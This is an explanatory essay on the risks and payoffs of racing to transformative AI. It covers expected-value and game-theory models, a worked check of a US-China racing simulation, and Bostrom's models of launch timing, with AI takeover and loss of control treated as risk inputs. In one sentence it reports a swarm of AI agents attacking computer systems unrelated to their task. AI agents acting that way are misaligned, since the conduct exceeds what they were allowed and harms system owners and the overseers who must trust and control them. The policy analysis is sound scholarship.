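# Racing to Transformative AI: Expected Value and the Spread of Outcomes

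## What is being compared when people ask whether to race

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The American funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, adopted the term in 2016 to explain its grants, but found that most readers imagined something too small. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* therefore charts six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and shows that they changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. LessWrong's *Transformative AI*, a reference entry on an online forum, notes that the term describes AI's effects. Two related terms describe its abilities instead. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match the best humans at every kind of mental work, and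 superintelligence would far surpass them.

Racing means developing transformative AI with the main aim of getting there before a rival, and giving up some caution to do so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a racer avoids rules and voluntary limits that would slow its own work, and tries to slow its competitors. The prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A country that merely wants a strong AI industry is not racing in this sense, just as countries with growing economies are not in a "GDP race".

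In late 2026, two contests overlap. A handful of companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are in what Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) calls an outright race for market share and investors' cash. The other contest is between the United States and China. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead, in the same week that Washington tightened China's access to advanced chips (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The two governments also agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and in November their presidents agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI.

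It is less clear whether China is pursuing the same goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry. Liu and Widder (2026) go further in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*. They compared how officials and online publics in both countries talked about DeepSeek, a Chinese model released in January 2025, and concluded that talk of a race helps to create one by justifying spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof that the race is real. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that a race to AGI had not begun, noting that governments invested little in the most advanced systems and that talent still moved between countries. That evidence is more than a year old. American officials now speak and act as though they are in a race, and a rival has to take that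 into account whatever its own aims.

### Two gambles

Nobody knows how transformative AI will turn out, so choosing how fast to develop it means choosing between gambles. Let 0 be the value of a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential, and let 1 be the value of a very good future. Suppose, as an invented example, that the fast option has an 80% chance of an outcome worth 1 and the slow option has a 95% chance of an outcome worth 0.75, with 0 otherwise in both cases. The slow option's best outcome is worth less, perhaps because the benefits come later or because a rival arrives first and shapes the world to its liking.

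| | Fast option | Slow option |
|---|---|---|
| Value if all goes well | 1 | 0.75 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 20% | 5% |
| Mean (expected value) | 0.80 | 0.7125 |
| Median | 1 | 0.75 |
| Variance | 0.16 | about 0.027 |

The expected value, or mean, is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. It is 0.80 × 1 = 0.80 for the fast option and 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.7125 for the slow one. The median is the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. With only two possible outcomes, it is the more likely one. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean, weighted by probability. The fast option's variance is 0.80 × 0.2² + 0.20 × 0.8² = 0.16, about six times the slow option's.

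So the fast option has the higher mean, the higher median and the wider spread. The median can be misleading here, because it can stay high when catastrophe is almost as likely as success. If the fast option's chance of success fell from 80% to 51%, its median would still be 1, but its mean would drop to 0.51. The mean does reflect this risk, and it can be used to calculate the break-even, which is the value of an input at which two options have equal expected value. In this example, the fast option breaks even when its chance of catastrophe is 28.75%. Above that, the slow option is better on average.

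Stochastic dominance is a stricter test that doesn't require averaging. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Anyone who prefers more value to less should then take it, however cautious or bold they are. Neither option here dominates the other. The slow one has the better chance of reaching any level up to 0.75 (95% against 80%), but only the fast one can reach anything higher. Someone who dislikes risk enough could therefore reasonably choose the slow option despite its lower mean.

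All these figures also depend on whose interests are counted. A person-affecting view counts only people alive now, some of whom will die before a late technology can help them. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live later, which makes extinction a much greater loss. A government may instead judge outcomes by its own country's survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the US government regards those two outcomes as equally bad, it compares 10% with 20% and builds. But suppose a Chinese system would also carry a 10% risk of loss of control. American restraint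 then leaves humanity with a 2% risk (a tenth of 20%) instead of 10%, so someone concerned only with human survival would hold back, even if they accepted all the government's probabilities.

### Racing compared with what?

Judging whether to race also means comparing racing with an alternative, and people on different sides of the debate often have different alternatives in mind.

The least attractive option is to stop alone while rivals continue. Critics of a moratorium tend to argue against this option. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a unilateral halt would give China an enormous advantage. The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

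A leader can also keep competing but go slower, using part of its lead to be more careful. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes roughly this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he wants developers to slow down enough to keep the work safe. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives an illustrative example. At full speed, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover might be 75%. Under a legal cap on the risk that each American company may run, it might fall to about 40%, with the United States still ahead of China. If a takeover is worth 0 and any other outcome is worth 1, the cap raises the mean from 0.25 to about 0.60 without requiring any foreign government to agree. The example illustrates why an argument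 against stopping unilaterally is not enough to justify going at full speed. Slowing at home might also slow China somewhat, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to copy or steal.

Slowing down together requires more of the rivals. Each keeps its own developers, but all accept the same limits and some way to check that the others comply. An agreed moratorium is the extreme case. Amodei's plan, which he first set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), would introduce milder limits in stages: independent evaluators inside each company, then common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as verification allows.

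The most far-reaching alternative to racing is an international project. Governments would give up their national efforts, and only one multinational body would build transformative AI, without time pressure.

The invented gambles show how much the choice of alternative matters. Let the fast option stand for racing and the slow one for stopping alone. Racing wins, 0.80 to 0.7125. Now suppose that an international project would give a value of 1 with a probability of 95%, for a mean of 0.95. Racing loses. But no government can simply choose such a project; it can only try to bring one about. If it holds back while it tries, and the attempt fails, it is left with the slow option. The attempt then matches racing on average when its chance of success is about 37%:

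0.95 × 0.37 + 0.7125 × 0.63 ≈ 0.80

That threshold depends heavily on how much a government would lose if the attempt failed. If it could go back to racing with its lead intact, it would lose almost nothing, so even a small chance of success would justify trying.

### Two dilemmas

Joint restraint looks attractive, but it lasts only if neither side gains by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of interdependent choices, offers two standard models of this problem. Advocates of racing usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give it the following payoffs, with A's listed first in each pair.

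| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Only the order of the numbers matters. Trust does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a side that was certain its rival would hold back would still race.

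This becomes a trust dilemma if racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, for example if its payoff is 2.5 instead of 4 and the other payoffs stay the same. Each side now does best to hold back if the other does, though it should still race if the other races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and each side races only out of fear that the other will. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence creates this kind of dilemma. A state that raced alone could provoke an attack by a frightened rival, lose control of what it built, or see a few people at home use the system to seize power, so winning might be worth less to it than mutual restraint.

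Suppose a government's payoffs are 3 for mutual restraint, 2.5 for racing alone, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. Holding back then has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that the rival also holds back exceeds 80%. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the corresponding payoffs are 10, 2, 1 and 0, and the chance need only exceed one in nine. (Their printed table matches their argument only if one reads the column player's payoff first.) Both sets of payoffs describe a trust dilemma, but the thresholds differ so much that a government cannot judge whether restraint is prudent just from knowing that it faces one.

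Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also want to move the discussion away from the prisoner's dilemma, but their revised payoffs don't quite support the move. They cut the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 to reflect its dangers, which leaves the ranking unchanged. They also cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint, because the winner may fail to gain a decisive advantage. Racing is then no longer strictly better in every case, but it is never worse. Both choices yield 3 if the rival holds back, and racing yields 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Their conclusion holds only if racing alone is worth at least slightly less than 3. Roussel and colleagues allow the ranking to change. In their model of two states, the cost of losing control, relative to the value of winning safely, does much to determine which game the states are in, and a close contest makes a race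 more likely. Since governments act on their perception of that cost, they could end up in a different game if they revised their view of the danger.

People take four positions on these comparisons. Advocates of racing argue that reaching transformative AI before a less careful or less benign rival makes the future better on average than letting that rival get there first, and one simulation of a contest between the United States and China supports this claim. Others favor speed even without a rival, because people alive today would miss benefits that came too late for them. Opponents of racing reply that an uncertain lead is not worth the added danger of war, loss of control and tyranny. Advocates of slowing down together believe that rivals share an interest in restraint and can secure it through agreements that each side can verify.

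## The case for racing, worked through in a simulation

Advocates of racing start from the premise that somebody will build transformative AI whatever the United States does, so American restraint would only change who builds it. Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that powerful AI is so simple to make that enough data and computing power almost produce it unaided. If one company held back, he thought, others would build it nearly as soon, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian governments would carry on. He saw no way to persuade those governments to stop, because the technology has so much economic and military value and nobody could enforce a halt.

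### Who builds it first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because a state could gain too much by cheating. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear warheads each, so neither could have escaped retaliation by secretly building more. A world with no nuclear weapons would be less stable, because the first state to rebuild a few could threaten everyone else. Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement on superintelligence would be unstable for the same reason. If a lead of a few months is decisive, states would be too tempted to start a secret crash program, or to race out of fear that the other side has started one.

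The premise also requires a rival that can build transformative AI. Aschenbrenner conceded in 2024 that Chinese models were at best level with the second tier of American ones, but he expected China to catch up by building more computing capacity and stealing American methods. In ten years it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could make chips of the generation used in Nvidia's A100, at perhaps two to three times the cost for equal performance. And American laboratories guarded their methods so poorly, he thought, that Chinese spies could take them. More recently, Amodei has ranked China second only to the United States in AI, but several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity. He regards chips and chip-making tools as the tightest constraint on powerful AI. If he is right, the United States can lengthen its lead by refusing to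 sell them to China, though it has less control over how close the race becomes if older chips are good enough, as Aschenbrenner believed.

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead would be worth. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligent systems to compress a century of military research into less than a decade, so that being one to three years ahead would bring a comparable advantage, perhaps enough to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used. The Gulf War is good evidence for what decades of progress can do on a battlefield,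 but the claim of a decisive advantage depends on AI delivering those decades in two years, and the war is no evidence of that. Amodei is more guarded about nuclear weapons. He doubts that they would reliably deter a state with powerful AI, and considers the stakes too high to rely on them.

Advocates also fear what an authoritarian winner would do at home. Past dictators needed soldiers and police officers who would obey them. Robotic forces would remove that limit, and with it the risk of a coup or a popular revolt. Aschenbrenner therefore thinks a dictatorship with superintelligence could last indefinitely. He says he objects because he is unsure what the right values are and wants to preserve the competition and experiment through which societies correct their mistakes, not because American values are better. Amodei shares the fear and names the Chinese Communist Party as his main concern,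 though he also lists democracies and AI companies as possible abusers.

Aschenbrenner also argues for a long lead on safety grounds. With a lead of two years rather than two months, a country can stop for six months at a dangerous moment, or move much of its computing power from making systems more capable to making them safer, and still be ahead. He would have the United States build a two-year lead, spend part of it on caution and, once the outcome was clear, offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference in return for limits on the most dangerous uses. He also warns that in a close contest both sides would abandon caution and even the winner might come near to destruction. His argument thus supports having a long lead much more strongly than running at full speed in a race that is already close.

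The US government makes a narrower case than Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who claim that an American victory would be better for the world. Its reasons are mostly about the benefits to Americans. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by President Trump that national security requires "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. The plan's introduction on the government's website says that victory will bring prosperity and security to the American people. Its home page adds a commercial reason, that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards. In September 2026, reporters asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins", and that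 winning would itself help to deal with the risks.

In January, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable. By September he had changed his mind and called for the slower pace he now favors, because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. He still wants the democracies to stay ahead, but in November he rejected the idea that his company's strategy amounts to rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

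### The inputs

In July 2024, a pseudonymous writer turned the argument into a Monte Carlo simulation. The writer expected to find that racing was the worse choice, and was surprised by the result. The simulation drew each uncertain quantity at random from a stated range, calculated the outcome, and repeated the process 100,000 times.

The simulation compares two American policies. In the first, the United States races China, and either country may win. In the second, the United States stops unilaterally, which is the weakest alternative to racing, and China builds transformative AI alone and in less of a hurry. The author imagined that the United States would still research alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and share the results with China, but did not assign that help a separate number.

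Extinction has a value of 0, and the average future under an international project has a value of 1. Futures can be worth more than 1, or less than 0 if they are worse than extinction. Each possible winner has its own set of inputs.

| | US first, in a race | China first, in a race | China alone, unhurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, early scenario (70% weight) | around 2035 | around 2036 | around 2040 |
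| Arrival, late scenario (30% weight) | around 2060 | around 2061 | around 2065 |
| Mean chance of catastrophe | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Mean value if no catastrophe occurs | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Standard deviation of that value | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it measures spread in the same units as the value itself.

**Arrival dates.** The author started from the work of the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In 2020, Cotra estimated 2052 as the median year in which someone could first afford to train transformative AI, and later moved the estimate to 2037. The American dates combine an early scenario, with a standard deviation of 5 years, and a late one, with a standard deviation of 20, for an overall median close to 2037. China's dates follow the same distribution but come one year later if it races, and another four years later if it doesn't. About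 2% of the American draws fall before 2024 because the author had no easy way to cut them off.

These dates are from 2024. In January 2026, Amodei thought that AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could be one or two years away. Making every date ten years earlier would not change the simulation's result, because the dates only determine which country wins, and the winner stays the same if both countries' dates move by the same amount. A narrower range of dates would make a difference, since a one-year lead matters more when arrival is uncertain by two years than by twenty.

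**Catastrophe.** The simulation uses a 10% risk for an American win, although the author's own forecast was about 55%. The risk for a Chinese win is higher, at 20%, because the author had the impression that the alignment problem had attracted less attention in China. The author did not set it higher still for three reasons. Success might depend mostly on whether alignment turns out to be easy, which is the same for everyone. A Chinese leadership that took the danger seriously could impose strict limits on its whole industry, whereas in the United States the issue might become partisan. China's officials are also more likely to have a technical education. The author expected China to be more careful without a race, and so lowered its risk to 15% in that case.

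Many advocates of racing would find 0.80 a surprisingly high value for a future in which China wins. The author reasoned that extinction is far worse than any likely government, that all governments would probably make poor use of humanity's long-term potential, and that which country was in charge at the start may matter little in the very long run. The author also cited China's reduction of poverty and the tolerable daily lives of most of its citizens, but set aside the persecution of the Uyghurs as needing separate consideration. Even if America won, the author saw about a 35% chance that the people in control of its system would ignore the public and take all power for themselves.

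To argue that the winner may not matter for long, the author asked whether a traveler in Europe today would notice if Carthage had defeated Rome. A reader replied that the traveler would notice if Carthage had then built a superhuman AI that shared its values. This is a good reply, and it is close to Aschenbrenner's point about permanent dictatorship. The influence of ancient victors faded because later generations could overturn what they had built, and an AI that enforces its makers' wishes might prevent that.

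### The results, checked by hand

| | Racing | Not racing |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.754 | 0.722 |
| Median | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Variance | 0.123 | 0.161 |

The code printed in the original mistakenly labels both sets of results as not racing. A later printout gives the mean for racing as 0.754 under the correct label, and a hand calculation confirms it.

That calculation starts with the chance that the United States wins. The program draws each country's arrival date independently, and each country can land in its early or late scenario, which makes four cases. If both land in the early scenario, China's date comes one year after the American one on average, and the difference between the dates is normally distributed with a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 years. The United States therefore wins 55.6% of the time in this case. The same method gives its chance of winning in the other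 three.

| Scenarios drawn | Chance of this case | Chance that the US is first |
|---|---|---|
| Both early | 49% | 55.6% |
| US early, China late | 21% | 89.6% |
| US late, China early | 21% | 12.2% |
| Both late | 9% | 51.4% |

Averaging the last column, weighted by the middle one, gives the leader about a 53% chance of winning. A one-year head start adds only about three percentage points to an even chance because the two countries' dates are drawn independently and often fall decades apart. The author acknowledged that drawing them independently is a flaw. If the technology proves hard, it will prove hard for both countries, and linking their dates would make the leader's chance of winning considerably higher.

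The rest is multiplication. The value of each branch is its chance of avoiding catastrophe times its mean value if it does:

US first: 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

China first, in a race: 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64

China alone, unhurried: 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.722

Racing leads to the American branch 53% of the time and to the hurried Chinese branch 47% of the time:

0.53 × 0.855 + 0.47 × 0.64 ≈ 0.754

Both means match the published ones to three decimal places, so comparing the averages doesn't require the program's 100,000 draws. Anyone can redo that comparison with other inputs in a minute. The draws are useful for the median and the spread.

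### Where the advantage comes from

It would be natural to suppose that racing wins because the United States is the safer developer. In fact the overall risk of catastrophe is almost the same under both policies. Racing brings a 53% chance of facing a 10% risk and a 47% chance of facing a 20% risk:

0.53 × 10% + 0.47 × 20% = 14.7%

Without a race the risk is 15.0%. American caution and Chinese haste nearly cancel out.

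The two policies differ mainly in the value of the futures that avoid catastrophe, which averages about 0.884 with racing and 0.85 without. If the risk were 15% in both cases, racing would still lead by 0.85 × (0.884 − 0.85) ≈ 0.029, about nine-tenths of its total advantage of 0.032. In this model, the case for racing therefore rests almost entirely on who wins. The safety of American laboratories does little more than offset the danger that the race itself creates.

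For the United States, racing is worth 0.133 more than leaving development to China if it wins and 0.082 less if it loses, because China is more dangerous when hurried and is likely to build a worse future. The possible gain is larger than the possible loss and slightly more probable, so racing has the higher expected value. But the advantage is only about 4%, and a modest increase in the danger that racing adds would make not racing the better choice.

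Racing would have a much larger advantage under its advocates' view of China. If both Chinese futures are worth half of what the author assumed, or 0.40 after a race and 0.425 without one, the mean falls to about 0.60 for racing and 0.36 for not racing. The gap between them grows from 0.03 to 0.24. Someone who expects a permanent tyranny can accept a good deal of extra danger to prevent it. This is the strongest numerical support in the simulation for Aschenbrenner's position, and it comes from changing the input on which he and the simulation's author most disagree.

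General pessimism about AI does not change which option has the higher mean. If every branch had half its present chance of avoiding catastrophe, both means would halve, to 0.377 and 0.361, and racing would still be ahead. A person who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone therefore has no reason on that ground alone to prefer leaving the field to China. They would also have to think that racing lowers the chance of survival enough to outweigh the benefit of an American victory. One reader argued along these lines, saying that the author had assumed the conclusion by treating safety as mostly a matter of luck, when the harm of a race is that it favors whoever spends least on safety.

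A ranking of the possible futures is not enough to choose between the policies, although another reader dismissed the exercise as false precision because a ranking would convey the same beliefs. Two people can agree that an American victory is best, a victory by an unhurried China second and one by a hurried China third, and still disagree about racing, because racing could lead to either the best or the worst of these results. They also need to know how far apart the results are and how likely each one is. The calculation is not meaningful to three decimal places, but it does show which assumptions determine which policy comes out ahead.

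The simulation holds two kinds of behavior fixed. China always responds to American withdrawal by taking four more years and more care, and neither government reacts to what the other does after that. The United States withdraws for good, even if China refuses to cooperate. Several readers pointed out that few supporters of a pause want this. Most would want the United States to resume if China did not join in, and that policy could do better than either of the two the author compared.

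### The spread of outcomes

In the simulation, racing has a higher mean and a smaller variance (0.123 against 0.161). People often describe racing as the bold choice, with a better average but a wider range of outcomes, like the fast option in the invented example of the two gambles.

Part of the published calculation understates the variance of both policies. In each draw, the program multiplies the value of the future by the chance of surviving. If an unhurried China had a catastrophe risk of exactly 15% and a future worth exactly 0.85, the program would record 0.7225 in every draw, and therefore no variance. The actual outcome would be either a catastrophe, worth 0, or a future worth 0.85, and the variance of that gamble is 0.85² × 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.092. The shortcut doesn't change the mean, but it leaves out much of the risk that the simulation is about.

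The correction is to draw survival or catastrophe in each case. The variance is then the average of the squared outcomes minus the square of the average outcome. A branch with a chance of survival *q*, a mean value *m* and a standard deviation *s* has an average squared outcome of *q*(*m*² + *s*²), because catastrophes contribute zero. For China alone:

0.85 × (0.85² + 0.45²) − 0.7225² ≈ 0.264

For racing, the average squared outcome is 0.90 × (0.95² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.869 if the United States wins and 0.80 × (0.80² + 0.50²) = 0.712 if China does. Weighting these by the chances of winning gives:

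0.53 × 0.869 + 0.47 × 0.712 − 0.754² ≈ 0.226

Both variances are much larger than the published ones, but racing still has the smaller variance. The medians also change, to about 0.84 for racing and 0.75 for not racing, and racing still has the higher one.

Racing narrows the spread of outcomes because it gives the United States a 53% chance of winning, and the author considered the future after an American victory fairly predictable. That future has a variance of 0.137, compared with 0.264 if an unhurried China wins and 0.302 if a hurried China wins. Not knowing who will win a race adds only about 0.012.

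Racing's narrower spread of outcomes depends on that confidence in the American future. The author gave that future a standard deviation of 0.25, half that of a Chinese victory in a race. Above about 0.38, racing would have the wider spread. At 0.50, the variance of racing would rise to about 0.316, with its mean unchanged. A smaller change to the standard deviation for an unhurried China, from 0.45 to just below 0.40, would also give racing the wider spread. The author had no data that could distinguish 0.45 from 0.40, so the claim that racing narrows the range of outcomes is much weaker than the claim that it raises the average.

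Greater danger also increases the variance of racing, but in this model it first removes racing's advantage in expected value. Suppose that a close contest of the kind Aschenbrenner warns about adds the same amount to both countries' risk of catastrophe in a race. Racing has the higher variance only once that amount reaches about 13 percentage points, which makes the risks 23% for the United States and 33% for China. By then the mean for racing has dropped to 0.64, below the 0.722 for not racing. Extra danger alone therefore cannot produce the familiar trade-off, in which racing has a better average but a wider spread.

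Including the author's worry about a seizure of power in the United States gives a similar result. If a seizure has a 35% chance of happening and would lower the value of the future by 0.8, it can bring the American standard deviation up to the crossover of 0.38 by itself, since 0.8 × √(0.35 × 0.65) ≈ 0.38. To keep the American mean at 0.95, however, an American future without a seizure would have to be worth 1.23, considerably more than the average future under an international project. If it is worth 1, and a future with a seizure is worth 0.2, the American mean falls to 0.72. Racing then has a lower average value than not racing, 0.64 against 0.72, and still has the narrower spread of outcomes. The familiar trade-off appears only when an American future might be much better than people expect as well as much worse.

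The wider spread of outcomes from not racing is also partly good news. The author used normal distributions, which are symmetrical, so a large standard deviation makes both excellent and terrible Chinese futures more likely. With survival drawn properly, the chance of an outcome worth more than 1.5 is about 6% if the United States does not race and 4% if it does. Neither policy stochastically dominates the other, as the author also noted. Those excellent futures may not be realistic, however. The author was unsure which distribution to use, and had a character in the post argue for lognormal distributions, which have a long upper tail and cannot fall below zero. Using them could change the medians and the chances of extreme outcomes, but would not change the comparison of means as long as each branch kept its own mean.

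If the United States does not race, China's system arrives about four years later than it would in a race. This delay does not affect any of these figures, because the simulation gives the same value to a good future whenever it begins. The author mentioned the extra years but did not assign them a value, because their value depends on whether life after transformative AI is better than life before it. The author expected that it probably would be, but noted that the Neolithic revolution, the change from foraging to farming, arguably made life worse for the people who went through it.

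## The case for speed even without a rival

Some people want transformative AI soon because of the lives it could save, and their argument would hold even if only one country could build it. The fullest version is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by Bostrom (2026), a philosopher long known for warning that advanced AI could end humanity. He objects to comparing the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas without superintelligence about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient immediately, but the disease will certainly kill the patient eventually. The patient might benefit from waiting for a better surgeon, but could die first.

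Bostrom takes a person-affecting view throughout the paper. He does not claim that this view covers all of ethics, and he leaves the impersonal view for later work.

### Launching now or never

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the gap between life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). If superintelligence ended aging, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if

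(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ · *m*₁) / (*q*₁ · *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the present hazard, or annual death rate (1/40, or 2.5%), and *m*₁ is the hazard after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after it. With a constant hazard *m*, the average remaining life is 1/*m* years, so a person's future is worth *q*₀/*m*₀ without superintelligence and *q*₁/*m*₁ after a successful launch. The condition holds when the chance of success multiplied by *q*₁/*m*₁ is larger than *q*₀/*m*₀.

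Doubling the quality of life after the launch would raise the highest acceptable risk only from 97.1% to 98.6%. The length of life matters far more. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life and did not improve its quality, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The limit also assumes that everyone gets the longer life. A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only billionaires got it. If the therapies reached one person in a hundred, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 54 years, and the limit would drop to 25%. Even at that limit, 99% of people would run the risk for no gain in lifespan.

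The 97% figure is easy to misread as a recommendation. Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Another reader pointed out that a plan to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would then be exactly as good, in this model, as a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the plan monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it to the gamble, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the simple model only shows when a launch raises life expectancy, and that it leaves out fairness and much else that affects whether a risk is acceptable.

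### Choosing a date

Few people want to give up superintelligence forever. Bostrom thinks that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone, would like someone to build it eventually. His main models therefore compare launch dates.

In these models the launch risk starts at *x*₀ and falls at a rate *r* as safety research advances. Waiting a little longer lowers the risk by about *r* · *x* per year. It also exposes each person to a 2.5% yearly chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − *x*. Subtracting a small amount for the value of the time lived while waiting, the gain and the loss balance when the risk has fallen to

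*x*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If the risk is already below *x*\*, it is best to launch at once. Otherwise the best wait is (1/*r*) · ln(*x*₀/*x*\*) years. Bostrom's results include the following.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | at once | at once | at once | at once | 16.9 years |
| 1% | at once | at once | at once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
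| 10% | at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. A reader who rebuilt the model found the slip, and the formula confirms the correction.)

The longest waits come at moderate rates of progress. If a starting risk of 80% falls by only 0.1% a year, waiting adds almost no safety while people keep dying, so it is best to launch at once. If it falls by 90% a year, nearly all the benefit arrives within two years, so there is little reason to wait longer. At rates between these extremes, each year brings a worthwhile improvement for a long time. Even so, at a starting risk of 50%, the formula never gives a wait as long as ten years at any rate of progress.

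Someone who cares less about the distant future has less reason to hurry toward a very long life. At a starting risk of 50% and 10% yearly progress, a discount rate of 3% a year raises the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. At 1% yearly progress, it raises the wait from zero to 29 years. But if life after the launch is also twice as good, those waits fall to 6.7 years and zero, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner. Bostrom also considers the possibility that extra years matter less to people who already have many, which generally lengthens the waits.

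The best time to launch depends on a person's age. If risk falls by 10% a year, the formula implies that someone with 10 years left to live should prefer a launch when the risk is about 48%, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait until it is about 13%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch, and that a society which gives extra weight to its worst-off members should move faster. He rejects the view that a person who has reached about seventy has already had a full life. He thinks its supporters mistake the hardships of old age, which superintelligence might remove, for a limit on the value of living.

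### Fast development, then a pause

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research just after a superintelligent system becomes available, followed by diminishing returns. Until then, researchers can study only the system's weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can examine it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their work.

In one of his schedules, risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. The first 16 months would remove almost half of the original risk, and the next five years less than a quarter of what was left. If the system were available today, the best pause before deployment would be about 4 months at a starting risk of 5%, 16 months at 20% or 50%, and just over six years at 80%.

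Each of these pauses ends exactly when one of the periods of progress ends. Their lengths depend on a schedule that Bostrom invented for illustration, so the general pattern matters more than the number of months. If safety work is most productive once the finished system exists, that is the best time to pause.

That is also an argument for reaching the finished system sooner. Suppose the system is ten years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then. If the starting risk is 20% or 50%, the best strategy in Bostrom's model is to skip the ten years altogether, if that were possible, and then pause for 16 months. Deployment would come 8.7 years before the system would otherwise have existed. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It assumes that the burst of safety progress would be just as large after hurried development.

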